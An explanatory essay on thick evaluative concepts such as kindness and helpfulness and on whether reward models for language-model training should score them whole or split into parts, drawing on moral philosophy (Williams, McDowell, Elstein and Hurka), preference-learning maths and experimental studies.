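# Decomposing Thick Evaluative Concepts When Training AI Reward Models

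## What is a thick concept, and how does a reward model learn one?

A thick concept both describes and evaluates whatever it applies to. Kind, cruel, tactful and selfish are standard examples. A thin concept, such as good, bad, right or wrong, evaluates with little or no description. The distinction comes from moral philosophy, but it now matters to people who train language models, because many of the qualities they want from a model are thick concepts and the usual training method relies on numerical scores. A reward model scores responses, and developers use those scores to train another model, called the policy. A developer who wants a score for kindness can have the reward model judge kindness as a whole, or have it score several parts of kindness and combine the results. Lists of such parts tend to mix properties that anyone can check with narrower evaluations.

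### Thick and thin concepts

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Thick Ethical Concepts* uses the word "selfish" to explain the contrast between thick and thin concepts. Calling an act selfish normally condemns it, but an act is selfish only if the agent put herself ahead of others to some degree. "Bad" has no such condition. "Kind" and "cruel" work like "selfish". A kind act has to involve some care for another person, whereas a good act might just be brave, fair or well timed.

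The philosopher Bernard Williams introduced the term "thick concept" in 1985. He called thick concepts both "world-guided" and "action-guiding". Whether one applies depends on how things are, and when it does apply, someone often has a reason to act. Philosophers have found no neutral definition more specific than that thick concepts combine description and evaluation, and they still dispute whether the two can be separated. The line between thick and thin concepts is also unclear. Samuel Scheffler objected to Williams that "just", "fair" and "impartial" are hard to classify as either, and suggested that thickness may come in degrees.

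### Whether "helpful" is thick

"Helpful" is hard to classify as thick or thin. *Decoding Alignment* (2025), a survey of how developers set values for their models, found that every initiative it examined aimed for helpfulness, harmlessness and truthfulness. Some critics of current practice call these concepts thin, because they see them as formal, universal notions without the local and historical detail that makes up people's ethical lives. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) instead argues that most evaluative concepts are thick, and gives helpfulness and honesty as its first examples.

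The thin reading has some merit. *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (2021), an early source of the "helpful, honest and harmless" formula, considers defining the terms so that being harmed is never in a person's best interest and withholding a benefit always counts as harm. Helpfulness and harmlessness then become a single criterion, roughly "serves the person's best interest", which is not much more descriptive than "good for them". The paper keeps the two separate only because treating active harm and withheld benefit as different cases is easier in practice.

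But developers usually mean more than that by "helpful". *The Ethics of Advanced AI Assistants* (2024) describes a helpful assistant as one that answers harmless questions concisely, asks relevant follow-up questions and redirects ill-informed requests. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the character Anthropic wants for its Claude models, calls helpfulness "a rich and structured notion" and lists five things to attend to: what the person immediately wants, the goal behind the request, unstated standards (such as not switching programming languages midway), the person's right to make their own decisions, and their wellbeing.

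A test from R. M. Hare, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, also suggests that "helpful" is a thick term. Hare counts a term as thick if its descriptive meaning is more firmly attached than its evaluative meaning. Everyone understands a complaint that a shop assistant was "too helpful", even though it uses the word as a criticism. But someone who calls a reply helpful when it ignored the question and aided nobody seems to be misusing the word. On Scheffler's scale, "helpful" probably sits above "good" and below "tactful".

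The critics may instead have a better complaint in mind, that instructions can use a thick word without explaining what it means. Edelman, Zhi-Xuan and colleagues (2025) point out in *Full-Stack Alignment* that "be helpful, harmless, and honest" doesn't explain what helpfulness involves. Their example is a student who asks for the answers to a take-home exam. Giving the answers, refusing, and explaining the ideas without the answers can each count as help. This is an objection to the instructions, though, and doesn't show that the concept of helpfulness is any less thick.

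### How comparisons become a score

Suppose a researcher tells a chatbot that a foundation has rejected the grant application she spent eight months on. The chatbot could give a brisk reply that starts with "I'm so sorry to hear that!", then say that most applications fail and list ten tips for the next round. Or it could give a quiet reply with no apology, saying that eight months is a long time to hope for something and offering to go through the reviewers' comments whenever she feels up to it. Many readers would find the quiet reply kinder, though an applicant with a resubmission due on Friday might not.

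Nobody can write down the one correct kind reply, but most people can say which of two replies is kinder. Liu, Shi and Sun (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a survey for statisticians, give this as a main reason why developers collect comparisons: tone and politeness are hard to teach from a single model answer, and comparing two responses is often much easier than composing an ideal one. Each item of data holds a prompt, the response a labeller preferred and the response the labeller passed over. The usual statistical model for such data is the Bradley-Terry model:

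P(y₁ ≻ y₂ | x) = σ( r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂) )

Here x is the prompt, and y₁ and y₂ are two responses to it. The left-hand side is the probability that a labeller prefers y₁ to y₂. The reward r(x, y) is a single number for response y to prompt x. The sigmoid function, σ(z) = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ), turns the difference in reward into a probability. Equal rewards give 0.5. If the reward for y₁ is one point higher, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is three points higher, about 0.95.

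Training adjusts r to make the recorded choices as probable as possible by minimising the average of −log σ(r(x, y_w) − r(x, y_l)), where y_w is the preferred response and y_l the other. If the model scores the quiet reply two points higher and the labeller prefers it, the pair's loss is about 0.13. If the model scores the same reply two points lower, the loss is about 2.13, and the correction is larger.

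The formula uses only the differences between rewards. Adding 100 to every reward leaves each probability unchanged, so a reward of 4.2 does not mean "fairly kind" or anything else by itself. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) advises against reading the raw score as an absolute utility. It recommends checking a reward model's calibration, its downstream effects, and its preference accuracy on pairs held out from training, which is the share of those pairs in which the response people preferred gets the higher score.

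Developers commonly build r by taking a pretrained language model and replacing its final output layer with a "head" that outputs one number. Liu and colleagues write the simplest version as r(x, y) = η·φ(x, y), where φ(x, y) is the list of numbers the language model uses to represent the prompt and response, and η is a list of learned weights. For the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA model, each list has 4,096 entries. So a single overall score is already a kind of weighted sum, but of features that nobody has chosen or named.

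The score reflects whatever aspects of the responses the labellers based their choices on, for the prompts they saw. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) warns that preference labels are judgements and not ground truth. A labeller may pick the longer response because it looks more helpful, or reward confidence in a wrong answer. The Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single reward, r, but this does not imply that human values are single numbers. If labellers answered "which reply is kinder?", r estimates kindness as they judge it, including their mistakes. If they answered "which reply do you prefer?", r mixes kindness with accuracy, length and taste.

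The score then trains the policy. The policy writes a response to a prompt, the reward model scores it, and an algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring responses become more probable. Formally, training seeks the policy π that maximises

E[ r(x, y) ] − β · KL( π ‖ π_ref )

where E is the average over prompts and over the policy's own responses. KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the policy has moved from its starting point π_ref, and β sets the price of moving. Without that penalty the policy may drift towards responses that exploit errors in r. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* is also the title of a textbook, *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), which gives the scale of the early recipe. InstructGPT, OpenAI's forerunner of ChatGPT, used about 33,000 prompts to train the reward model and 31,000 to train the policy against it. Recipes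 have since grown many more stages, and some of those stages replace the reward model with automatic checks on mathematics or code. No automatic check of that sort exists for kindness, so a learned or prompted scorer has to do the work.

### What a preference leaves out

A label on the grant replies records that the quiet one won, but not why. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues argue that "preference" is itself an extremely thin concept, a bare ordering of two options, and that a utility function representing preferences is therefore thin too. People construct their preferences from reasons, and thick concepts supply the content of those reasons. A system that learns only the ordering is therefore unlikely to extend it to new cases in ways people would endorse.

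They then consider an obvious fix, which is to treat qualities such as helpfulness and aesthetic quality as features and define the reward over them. They think this helps but falls short, for two reasons. First, a utility function assumes that values always trade off against one another, and sometimes they may not. Second, evaluative concepts do not reduce to observable features. Judging an action helpful means estimating what the other person was trying to do and then judging whether the action advanced it. The second reason is an objection to lists of surface features, but a weaker objection to splitting a concept into parts, since their own account of helpfulness has two steps that a developer could score separately.

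Edelman and colleagues extend the criticism to written principles and propose "thick models of value" as the alternative. These are structured representations of values that should distinguish values from passing tastes and addictions, represent shared norms as well as individual wants, and carry over to new situations. They use "thick" more broadly than Williams does. Their sense draws on thick concepts and on "thick description", the anthropologists' term for describing both what people do and its social meaning, and it excludes any representation that lacks justification or structure. A thick model of value could therefore represent a thin concept. Edelman and colleagues list "still mostly theoretical" and "few existing implementations" among the problems of the approach.

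### One score or several

Undivided scoring uses the function r(x, y) as it stands, with one number for the whole concept. Decomposed scoring replaces it with

r(x, y) = g( f₁(x, y), …, fₖ(x, y) )

where each f scores one part, k is the number of parts, and g is the aggregation rule that turns the part scores into one reward. The f's may be trained models, or a judge, meaning a language model prompted to score each part in turn.

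Critics usually object that the undivided design is opaque. *Open Rubric System* (2026) argues that a single learned number compresses mixed preferences, can hide which criterion drove a judgement, and makes errors hard to trace. The paper's own system compares two responses criterion by criterion and combines the results outside the judge. A decomposed design still compresses preferences, but it does so in g, which people can at least read.

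The choice of g can change which reply counts as kinder. In an invented example, the brisk reply scores 0.8 for warmth, 0.3 for respect and 0.9 for usefulness, and the quiet reply scores 0.7, 0.7 and 0.5. A plain average puts the brisk reply ahead, 0.67 to 0.63, while a rule that takes the lowest score puts the quiet reply ahead, 0.5 to 0.3. The part scores are the same in both cases, so the verdict on kindness depends on whether g lets usefulness make up for disrespect. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues would add a third outcome. In their model of human choice, people first evaluate options under distinct concepts and then weigh those evaluations against each other, which can leave two options unranked. A g that always returns a single number cannot leave options unranked.

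### Two kinds of part

Some parts of a thick concept are evaluative sub-concepts, which are themselves evaluations, such as warmth and respect. Others are base properties, which someone can check without judging whether they are good, such as whether a reply contains an apology. As a rough test, a part is a base property if two people who disagree about the kindness of a reply could still be expected to agree about that part. They will agree on whether the brisk reply contains an apology, but they may well disagree on whether it is respectful, because people who disagree about kindness tend to disagree about respect for the same reasons. The distinction is blurred in places. For example, philosophers have questioned whether even "honest" is partly evaluative or purely descriptive.

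Base properties are easy to check, but a reply can easily satisfy them without being kind. In the grant example, readers who prefer the quiet reply would say that the apology check favours the wrong one. Evaluative sub-concepts such as "respectful" stay closer to what people mean by "kind", but "respectful" is itself a thick concept, so scoring it raises a smaller version of the original problem. Developers' lists include both kinds. For example, *Decoding Alignment* collects aspects of harmlessness that include personally identifiable information, which is close to a base property, and politeness, which is an evaluative sub-concept.

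Developers also choose whether to use a fixed list of parts for every prompt or write criteria for each one. This choice is independent of the previous one, as the grant example shows.

| | Base properties | Evaluative sub-concepts |
|---|---|---|
| **Fixed list** | Contains an apology; has fewer than 150 words | Is warm; is respectful |
| **Written for this prompt** | Mentions the eight months; offers to read the reviewers' comments | Takes the lost work seriously; gives no more advice than she can use today |

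Developers call such a list of criteria a rubric, and some now use rubrics as training rewards. According to *CDRRM* (2026), experts wrote early rubrics as fixed lists, which did not scale, while automatic extraction often produces redundant or conflicting rules. *Many Voices, One Reward* (2026) describes newer methods that train models to write a rubric for each question, but often need reference answers or preference labels. Criteria for a single prompt can mention the eight months, which no general list of the parts of kindness would. But the f's then change from prompt to prompt, so a score of 0.8 here and a score of 0.8 on a question about a bereavement may share no criteria.

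## Can kindness be divided into a description and an evaluation?

If some combination of base properties picks out all and only the kind replies, a checklist of those properties would be an easy way to score kindness. Developers could use the checklist to identify kind replies, then add the judgement that kind replies are good. Moral philosophers have argued since the 1950s about whether thick concepts can be separated into a description and an evaluation in this way. Much of the later debate responds to an argument that John McDowell published in 1981.

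### McDowell's outsider

McDowell was attacking non-cognitivism, the view that moral judgements express attitudes, such as approval, and not beliefs that could be true or false. On that view, someone who calls an act cruel is reacting to some feature of the act, and an observer should be able to identify the feature without having the reaction. McDowell denied that this is always possible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy sets out his reasoning in steps, which in plainer words are these:

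1. If a concept is a non-evaluative description plus an evaluation, and the description covers exactly the things the concept covers, then a person could master the concept's use without understanding its evaluative point.
2. Nobody could master its use without understanding its evaluative point.
3. So the concept is not a description of that sort plus an evaluation.

In philosophy, a concept's extension is the set of things it applies to. To master an extension, a person has to apply the word correctly to new cases and recognise their own mistakes, not just memorise verdicts.

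Premise 2 rests on a thought experiment, which works well with the word "lewd". An outsider cannot share, even in imagination, the sexual morality behind the word. Insiders tell him that a certain dance is lewd, that a nude statue is not, and that a remark at dinner was lewd, although it would not have been if a doctor had made it at work. He can memorise all this, and he may notice that lewd things have something to do with sexual display. But he has to guess which features matter in a new case, such as an advertisement, because the old cases are grouped by how insiders react to them. Many philosophers find it implausible that he could ever do better than guess, even with a richer descriptive vocabulary.

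This outsider is an extreme case. McDowell accepted that someone could predict a community's usage without sharing its admiration for a virtue. *From thick to thin* (Elstein and Hurka, 2009) quotes the passage in which he denies only that a person could do it "without even embarking on an attempt to make sense of their admiration". An anthropologist who rejects the community's sexual morality but can imagine her way into it is therefore not an outsider in McDowell's sense.

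Failed attempts to write the descriptions also give premise 2 some support. Hilary Putnam considered whether the descriptive part of "cruel" could be "causes deep suffering". Surgeons before anaesthesia caused terrible pain but were not normally cruel. Someone who debauches a young person to keep them from fulfilling a great talent may be extremely cruel, even if the victim never feels obvious pain. So the description includes acts that aren't cruel and misses some that are. Using an apology check to test for kindness has the same problem for readers who prefer the quiet reply to the grant applicant. These failures don't prove that a better description is impossible.

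### What the argument refutes

Many philosophers take McDowell to have shown that thick concepts have no separable parts. Whether he did depends on how four theses fit together.

| Thesis | Claim | Who holds it |
|---|---|---|
| **Separability** | The evaluative and non-evaluative aspects of a thick concept are distinct components, which someone could at least in principle pull apart | R. M. Hare, Simon Blackburn, Stephan Burton, Daniel Elstein and Thomas Hurka, Brent Kyle |
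| **Inseparability** | A thick concept is an irreducible fusion of evaluation and description | Bernard Williams, Hilary Putnam, Simon Kirchin, Debbie Roberts, Edward Harcourt and Alan Thomas |
| **Descriptive Equivalence** | For every thick concept, someone has or could acquire a purely non-evaluative description with the same extension, and could understand that description independently of the concept | Implied by the analyses that C. L. Stevenson, Hare and the early Blackburn gave |
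| **Shapelessness** | The things an evaluative concept applies to share no unifying non-evaluative similarity | McDowell, on a common reading, and most defenders of Inseparability |

The case against Separability then has this form:

Separability → Descriptive Equivalence → an outsider could master the concept

If no outsider could master the word "lewd", then Descriptive Equivalence is false. This refutes Separability only if Separability implies Descriptive Equivalence, meaning that anyone who divides "lewd" into a description and an evaluation must accept that the description alone settles what is lewd.

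Some words can be divided into a description and an evaluation. Elstein and Hurka give the example of the slur "Kraut", which means "is a German" with contempt added. People can tell whom the word applies to without understanding the contempt. Elstein and Hurka concede that McDowell's argument defeats any analysis of "courageous" or "kindly" on this model, and that several separabilists had offered such analyses. But they deny that separabilists, who think evaluative concepts like these can be divided, have to analyze them this way.

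Philippa Foot came close to this model for "rude" in 1958. She argued that anyone who grants that a remark causes offence by indicating a lack of respect cannot consistently deny that it is rude. Critics point to the parallel inference for "lewd", where a person can grant that something is an overt sexual display and still refuse to condemn it, so the description alone doesn't commit anyone to the evaluation. Foot's description would not help a developer much anyway, because "indicates a lack of respect" is hardly a base property.

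Shapelessness is a claim about the things a word applies to, and goes beyond the word's meaning. Kind acts might share a non-evaluative feature that no competent speaker can state and only research could find, just as nobody could have worked out from the meaning of "water" that water is H₂O. Shapelessness rules out even a hidden feature like this. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy suggests that this is McDowell's real conclusion, because his outsider could use such a feature if it existed. Shapelessness is also the thesis most relevant to reward models, since training might pick up a regularity that speakers follow but can't describe.

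### Analyses that keep the parts separate

A separabilist who wants to answer McDowell's objection needs an analysis in which the description only partly determines what a thick term applies to. Burton proposed one in 1992, on which a thick term means "x is E in virtue of some particular instance of D", where E is an evaluation and D a description. "Selfish" would mean roughly that an act is bad in a certain way because of some particular instance of putting oneself before others.

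The argument depends on the words "particular instance." Taking a benefit for yourself may not be selfish when two other people could each have had the same benefit, but it may be when seven others could have. Both acts are instances of D, but only the second is bad because of it. The details that make the difference are not part of what "selfish" means, so an outsider who grasps D still can't tell which acts insiders will call selfish. This dependence on context would also be hard to reproduce with a fixed weighted sum of part scores.

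Burton's critics ask what picks out the right instances. If a person must already understand "selfish" to pick them, the analysis is circular. Elstein and Hurka object instead that Burton gives up universalisability, the principle that if some properties make one act good, they make every act that has them good. On Burton's view, any property, even one as specific as equality between shares, will be good-making in some instances and not in others.

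Elstein and Hurka keep the principle and offer two patterns of analysis. Their first has two parts, a global evaluation and an incomplete description:

x is T = x is good (or bad), and there are some properties of type A such that x has them and they make anything that has them good (or bad).

The meaning of the word specifies type A but not the particular properties. For example, an egalitarian thinks equal distributions are "distributively just", while someone else thinks people should receive what they deserve. If each put a complete description into the meaning of "just", they would be using different concepts and could not disagree about whether a single concept applies to a given distribution. On Elstein and Hurka's pattern, they share a concept whose description specifies only that the relevant properties belong to distributions as distributions, and they disagree about which of those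 properties make a distribution good.

The same pattern fits "selfish" when the word criticises an act regardless of its motive. Type A then contains the properties an act has because it brings about the agent's happiness instead of other people's. A strict impartialist will say it is selfish to choose 10 units of happiness for yourself over 11 for others. Someone who thinks morality permits some self-preference will not call that selfish, but will still call it selfish to choose 10 over 1,000. Neither can call an act of pointless cruelty selfish if it brings the agent nothing.

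According to Elstein and Hurka, virtue words need a second, three-part pattern, in which the description itself contains an evaluation. To call an act courageous is to say that it is good, and that it is good because it involves accepting harm or risk for the sake of goods greater than the harm. The word "good" evaluates the act, while "goods greater than the harm" evaluates its goal, and a person can judge the goal without having any view about courage. The Spartans at Thermopylae were courageous because preserving Greek civilisation outweighed their deaths. Someone who resists a robber demanding "a nickel or your life" is foolhardy because a nickel isn't worth the risk of death.

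This pattern also accounts for Putnam's examples of cruelty. If cruelty involves causing an evil because one wants it or is indifferent to it, the surgeons were not cruel, because they neither wanted the pain nor were indifferent to it. The person who ruined a young talent was cruel, because the loss of that talent is an evil whether or not it causes pain.

Elstein and Hurka give no formula for "kind". Their closest formula is for "benevolent", and it combines the two patterns. On this formula, a benevolent thing is good because it stands in some favouring relation to something good. They leave the relation open because philosophers disagree about it. Henry Sidgwick thought virtues were traits that cause good results, and W. D. Ross thought they were desires aimed at good results. Kyle, who published his own separabilist account in 2020, roughly analyses "kind" as "good to someone as an end".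 He treats thick concepts as expansions of thin ones, as "ready" can expand to "ready for work". In the table below, only Kyle's entry for "kind" is his own, and the others adapt each pattern to the word.

| Analysis | Selfish | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| **Burton** | Bad in a certain way because of a particular instance of putting oneself first | Good in a certain way because of a particular instance of caring for someone |
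| **Elstein and Hurka, two parts** | Wrong because of some property, left open, that acts have through serving the agent's happiness over other people's | Good because of some property, left open, that acts have through helping someone else |
| **Elstein and Hurka, three parts** | Bad because it involves caring more about one's own good than its value warrants | Good because it favours, in some way left open, what is good for another person |
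| **Kyle** | No analysis given | Good to someone as an end |

The three-part version explains the disagreement about the grant applicant better than the others do. Readers can agree that both replies favour her good and still disagree about what her good is that evening. The quiet reply looks kinder if her good is comfort, but the list of ten tips may be kinder if she has a resubmission due on Friday. *From thick to thin* raises a similar question about benevolence, asking whether it is benevolent to want someone to know an important truth that won't make her any happier. It is if knowledge is good in itself. The same question arises about kindness when a chatbot tells the applicant her proposal was weak.

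So Separability, even if true, gives little support to a checklist of base properties. On every analysis in the table, removing the evaluation leaves a description that covers too much, such as "an act that concerns another person's interests". A developer who followed Elstein and Hurka would use base properties to rule replies out, but would still need a scorer to judge what is good for the person and how well the reply serves it. Both judgements are evaluations, though narrower than judging whether the reply is kind.

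### How defenders of Inseparability reply

Jonathan Dancy rejects the idea of an incomplete description. He says he does not understand "not enough descriptive meaning", because any amount is enough to be the whole meaning of some neutral word. Elstein and Hurka agree that the descriptive part of "distributively just" could be the whole meaning of a word, but answer that this word would apply to all distributions, while "just" applies only to some. Their answer seems right, because Dancy's point shows only that the description has an extension, which they never denied.

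A better reply targets the embedded evaluation. The three-part analysis requires that people can judge which goals are good before they judge whether pursuing them shows courage or integrity. But perhaps people find out which goals are good in the relevant sense by asking what integrity would require. Elstein and Hurka answer that "good" would then have to mean something different in each virtue. A person could know that a goal was worth dying for and still not know whether it was worth sticking to in the face of distractions, which is very hard to believe. They accept that people sometimes learn what is good through the virtues, but insist that the goodness of the goal explains the virtue and not the reverse.

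That answer is convincing for courage but may be less so for kindness. The Spartans' goal was separate from the fighting, whereas what was good for the applicant that evening may include being treated kindly. A scorer judging "what is good for her" might therefore be relying on a sense of kindness without noticing.

Elstein and Hurka credit Kirchin with a further reply, which is that even if the embedded evaluation is granted, there is a second gap. On this view, someone who knew exactly which goals were good would still need more judgement to say which acts showed integrity, and no rule could capture that judgement. Elstein and Hurka accept that there is a gap, because their combined pattern leaves part of the description open, but they ask for a reason to think it is wider and say they haven't found one.

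Defenders of Inseparability also offer a positive account. Harcourt and Thomas compare the relation between "courageous" and "good" to the relation between "red" and "coloured". Everything red is coloured, but red is not "coloured plus something else", because nobody can name the something else without mentioning red. If kindness is related to goodness in that way, no description is left once the goodness is taken out. The comparison illustrates the view but assumes the point in dispute, since a separabilist will say that kindness is goodness plus care for another person.

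Blackburn also objects to Inseparability on moral grounds. His example is men who call adult women "cute", and so respond with admiration to an infantile, unthreatening manner. He argues that to criticise this response, people need to separate the manner from the admiration and say that the manner doesn't merit it. Defenders of Inseparability can reply that "cute" still entails a general description, something to do with seeming childlike, and that a critic can deny that any such quality makes admiring an adult appropriate. But a critic who can do this has already separated much of the description from the evaluation.

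### Can speakers take the evaluation back?

Some philosophers doubt that evaluation is part of the meaning of thick words, which both sides in this dispute usually assume. Blackburn has at times suggested that the evaluation is only an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without strictly saying it. If a friend invites you to a party and you answer "I have to work", you convey that you won't come without saying so. Pekka Väyrynen thinks instead that the evaluation is part of the background speakers normally take for granted. On either view, description and evaluation are easy to separate, because the evaluation isn't part of the word's meaning.

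Speakers can usually cancel what a sentence implicates, but not what it entails. Someone can say "I have to work, but I don't mean I'm not coming" without contradicting herself, but if she calls Tom a bachelor and adds that she isn't saying he is unmarried, she does contradict herself. Willemsen and Reuter (2021), in *Separating the evaluative from the descriptive*, used this difference as an experimental test. They recruited 868 native English speakers and analysed the answers of the 779 who passed a short training in what "contradict" means. Each person read sentences of one type, such as "Amy is rude, but by that I am not saying something negative about Amy", and rated from 1 to 9 whether the speaker contradicted herself. The thick terms were six positive and six negative adjectives, which some participants saw applied to a person's behaviour and others to a person's character.

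| What the speaker took back | Mean contradiction rating |
|---|---|
| An implicature that depends on the occasion | 2.70 |
| An implicature that a word such as "some" usually carries | 3.04 |
| The evaluation in a positive thick term (behaviour, character) | 5.98, 6.22 |
| The evaluation in a negative thick term (behaviour, character) | 7.29, 7.21 |
| Something the sentence strictly entails | 7.33 |

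The evaluation in a thick term was much harder to take back than an implicature. It was slightly but significantly easier to take back than an entailment when positive and negative terms were pooled, but negative terms alone did not differ significantly from entailments. Willemsen and Reuter did not test "kind". The nearest words they tested were "compassionate", at 6.60 for behaviour, and "friendly", at 6.44, while "cruel" reached 8.05 and "honest" only 5.12. The comparison with entailments is rougher than the averages suggest, because the four entailments ranged from 6.10 to 8.14 and "compassionate" scored higher than the lowest of them.

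These results count against the idea that the evaluation is an ordinary implicature, but not against Väyrynen's view, which also predicts that flat denials will sound wrong. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that speakers can drop the evaluation less directly. For example, someone can say that she enjoyed a carnival, that it wasn't lewd, and that she hopes next year's will be, and she plainly isn't hoping for something bad. The experiment also can't decide between Separability and Inseparability because, as Willemsen and Reuter note, high contradiction ratings fit an inseparable concept as well as they fit one with an evaluative component in its meaning. Low ratings would have been a serious problem for both views.

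The gap between positive and negative terms was a new finding that no theory of thick concepts had predicted. Perhaps people can make sense of "honest, but I'm not saying that's good" because they can easily think of someone who was too honest. The speaker would then be reversing the evaluation, not dropping it. Willemsen, Baumgartner and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluative Deflation, Social Expectations, and the Zone of Moral Indifference*, tested this by having the speaker deny both a positive and a negative evaluation. For example, the speaker called what Tom did courageous, said that she was not saying anything positive or negative about it, and added "I mean this in a fully neutral way". Each of 700 participants judged a single sentence. Negative thick terms again scored well above the midpoint of 5, while positive ones averaged 4.90.

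Hardly anyone gave a rating near that average. The most common answers for positive terms were 1 and 9, so people found the neutral use either perfectly consistent or flatly contradictory. Willemsen and colleagues conclude that positive terms have two uses, one that praises and a "deflated" one that reports only that someone behaved as decent people do. In a second study, 340 participants rated how far behaviour departed from what they would expect. Ratings averaged 1.66 points away from "exactly what I expect" for negative terms and 0.91 for positive terms. In a third study, readers took a positive term as giving little or no praise when the person it described had only met expectations.

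Each participant in the first study saw only one sentence, so the split in the ratings is between people. Some may be stricter about what counts as a contradiction. But if the two uses are real, they should affect kindness labels. One labeller may call any decent reply kind, while another reserves the word for replies that deserve praise, and they will disagree about ordinary replies even when they see the same things in them. Asking which of two replies is kinder should reduce the problem, because neither labeller has to decide how kind a reply must be to count as kind.

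### Must a learnable concept have a pattern?

Shapelessness makes it hard to explain how anyone learns an evaluative word. *Ethical Particularism and Patterns* (Jackson, Pettit and Smith, 2000) starts from the way new descriptions of an act change our moral judgement of it. Someone hears that an act broke a promise and thinks it was wrong. She then hears that breaking the promise saved a life, and decides it was right, until she learns that many more lives were lost as a result and returns to her first view.

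Their argument against Shapelessness goes roughly as follows. People learn a moral word from a finite number of examples, then apply it to new cases, largely in agreement with one another. If the examples had nothing in common, learners would have nothing to carry over to the next case. So the things the word applies to must follow a pattern. And since words apply to things because of how those things are, a description should be able to capture that pattern.

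A defender of Shapelessness can accept everything up to the last step, including that there is a pattern, because the pattern may be evaluative. Kind acts may resemble each other in taking another person's good seriously, and it may be impossible to say what that means in all cases without evaluative words. A learner who can recognise that similarity can apply "kind" to new cases, but without that ability they are in the position of the outsider puzzling over "lewd". Tsu (2013), in *Shapelessness and predication supervenience*, concludes that Jackson and his colleagues give no compelling reason to reject Shapelessness, and that there is some good reason to believe it.

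Most philosophers accept that two acts cannot differ in kindness without also differing in some non-evaluative way, so a complete list of descriptions of every possible kind act would, in a sense, be a non-evaluative description of kindness. But the list would be endless, and the acts on it might have nothing in common except being kind. Shapelessness is the claim that kind acts share no real non-evaluative similarity, which is compatible with the existence of such a list. The disagreement is therefore about whether a finite learner could follow an evaluative pattern without some simpler descriptive pattern underlying it. That is partly an empirical question. "Kind" should be an easier case for Jackson and his colleagues than "right", because thick concepts restrict what they apply to much more than thin ones do.

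### What each view predicts for a learner

None of these philosophers was writing about machine learning, but their views suggest different things about what a learner needs. If Descriptive Equivalence is true, a learner given only the right list of base properties could match insiders on new cases. Separate scores for warmth or respect would be convenient but not necessary.

Elstein and Hurka's analyses suggest something in between. The descriptive part of "kind" narrows the kinds of properties a learner has to consider, and the learner then needs to know which of them insiders count as good-making. An outsider might pick that up from examples. After seeing enough verdicts from an egalitarian community, he could notice that its members call equal distributions just, and predict their next verdict without caring about equality. Elstein and Hurka hold that some property always fixes a thick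 term's extension, so labels plus base properties might be enough if the good-making properties are simple. If they are not, the learner will need scores for the embedded evaluations, such as how well a reply serves the applicant's good.

On an inseparabilist view, those scores should help too, but for a different reason. Whoever gives them already understands kindness and lets that understanding shape the scores. If Inseparability and Shapelessness are both true, a learner restricted to base properties, however many it has, will do well only on cases like the ones it trained on and will go wrong where a new situation makes the old signs of kindness irrelevant.

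A reward model that learns to score kindness well does not refute McDowell, because it is not an outsider. Insiders supply its labels, though that alone would not settle the matter, since an outsider can also find out which acts insiders call lewd. But insiders also wrote the text on which developers pretrain the underlying language model, and that text is full of praise, blame and reasons for both. Evaluation also shows up in measurable patterns of word use. *Tracing thick and thin concepts through corpora*, by Reuter, Baumgartner and Willemsen, presents a method for telling evaluative adjectives such as "courageous" from descriptive ones such as "narrow" by how people use them in large collections of text, including how often "truly" and "really" come before them. A model trained on such text may have learned the evaluative similarities that McDowell's outsider lacks, whether or not it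 understands anything.

Even if a reward model's scores match insiders' verdicts, that does not establish Descriptive Equivalence, which requires a description that a person could understand independently of the concept. The model's input is only a string of characters, which is as non-evaluative as a description can be, so matching scores would mean that some function of the characters matches the verdicts. But inside the network that function is several thousand unnamed numbers, which do not provide the required description. The numbers might reflect a real non-evaluative similarity between kind replies or an evaluative similarity learned from the text, and good scores alone can't show which.

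A model that used only base properties would be a better test. Its developers would choose properties such as whether a reply mentions the eight months or how many words it has, and would measure them without using a language model to judge the replies. They would fit the model to insiders' verdicts on some situations and test it on situations of a different sort, so that a local habit, such as apologising in customer service, could not explain a good result. Success across a wide range of situations would count against Shapelessness, at least for kindness, because the model would be using only non-evaluative similarities. Failure would be harder to interpret, since a poor choice of properties or too few labelled examples could also cause it.

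## When should splitting a concept make it easier to learn?

A model that scores kindness from a list of parts can fail because the list is poor or because the model was trained on too few labelled examples. A short list leaves fewer quantities to estimate, so the model needs less data. But if the list omits something that matters to kindness, labelling more examples will not remove the resulting error.

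### Estimation and omission

*Leveraging Sparsity for Sample-Efficient Preference Learning* (Yao, He and Gastpar, 2025) describes how estimation error shrinks with data. It represents each response as a list of d features and assumes that the true reward is a weighted sum of those features. The learner knows the features and estimates the weights from n comparisons. Error is the average squared gap between the true and the estimated difference in reward between two responses. If people choose as the Bradley-Terry model or a similar one predicts, the lowest error that any method can guarantee is proportional to d/n.

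Scoring k parts instead of d features cuts the number of weights to k, but it adds an error ε for whatever the parts omit. With all constants set to 1, the two designs have these errors:

undivided: d/n

decomposed: k/n + ε

The split and undivided models break even at n = (d − k)/ε comparisons. Suppose a developer has ten parts with known scores (k = 10), the undivided model has 1,000 dimensions (d = 1,000), and omissions add 0.05 to the squared error (ε = 0.05). The break-even point is then 990/0.05, or 19,800 comparisons. An ε of 0.05 corresponds to a typical error of about 0.22 in the reward difference, which is enough to make the model predict 56 to 44 when the choice is actually even.

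| Comparisons | Ten parts (10/n + 0.05) | Undivided, 1,000 dimensions | Undivided, 100 dimensions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.060 | 1.000 | 0.100 |
| 1,800 | 0.056 | 0.556 | 0.056 |
| 19,800 | 0.051 | 0.051 | 0.005 |
| 100,000 | 0.050 | 0.010 | 0.001 |

The last column accounts for pretraining. A language model trained on a lot of text about kindness may represent replies so that only about 100 dimensions matter, in which case the break-even point drops to 1,800. The lower bound proved by Yao and colleagues gives some support for counting effective dimensions this way, because it depends on how many independent directions the compared replies differ in, not on the total number of features.

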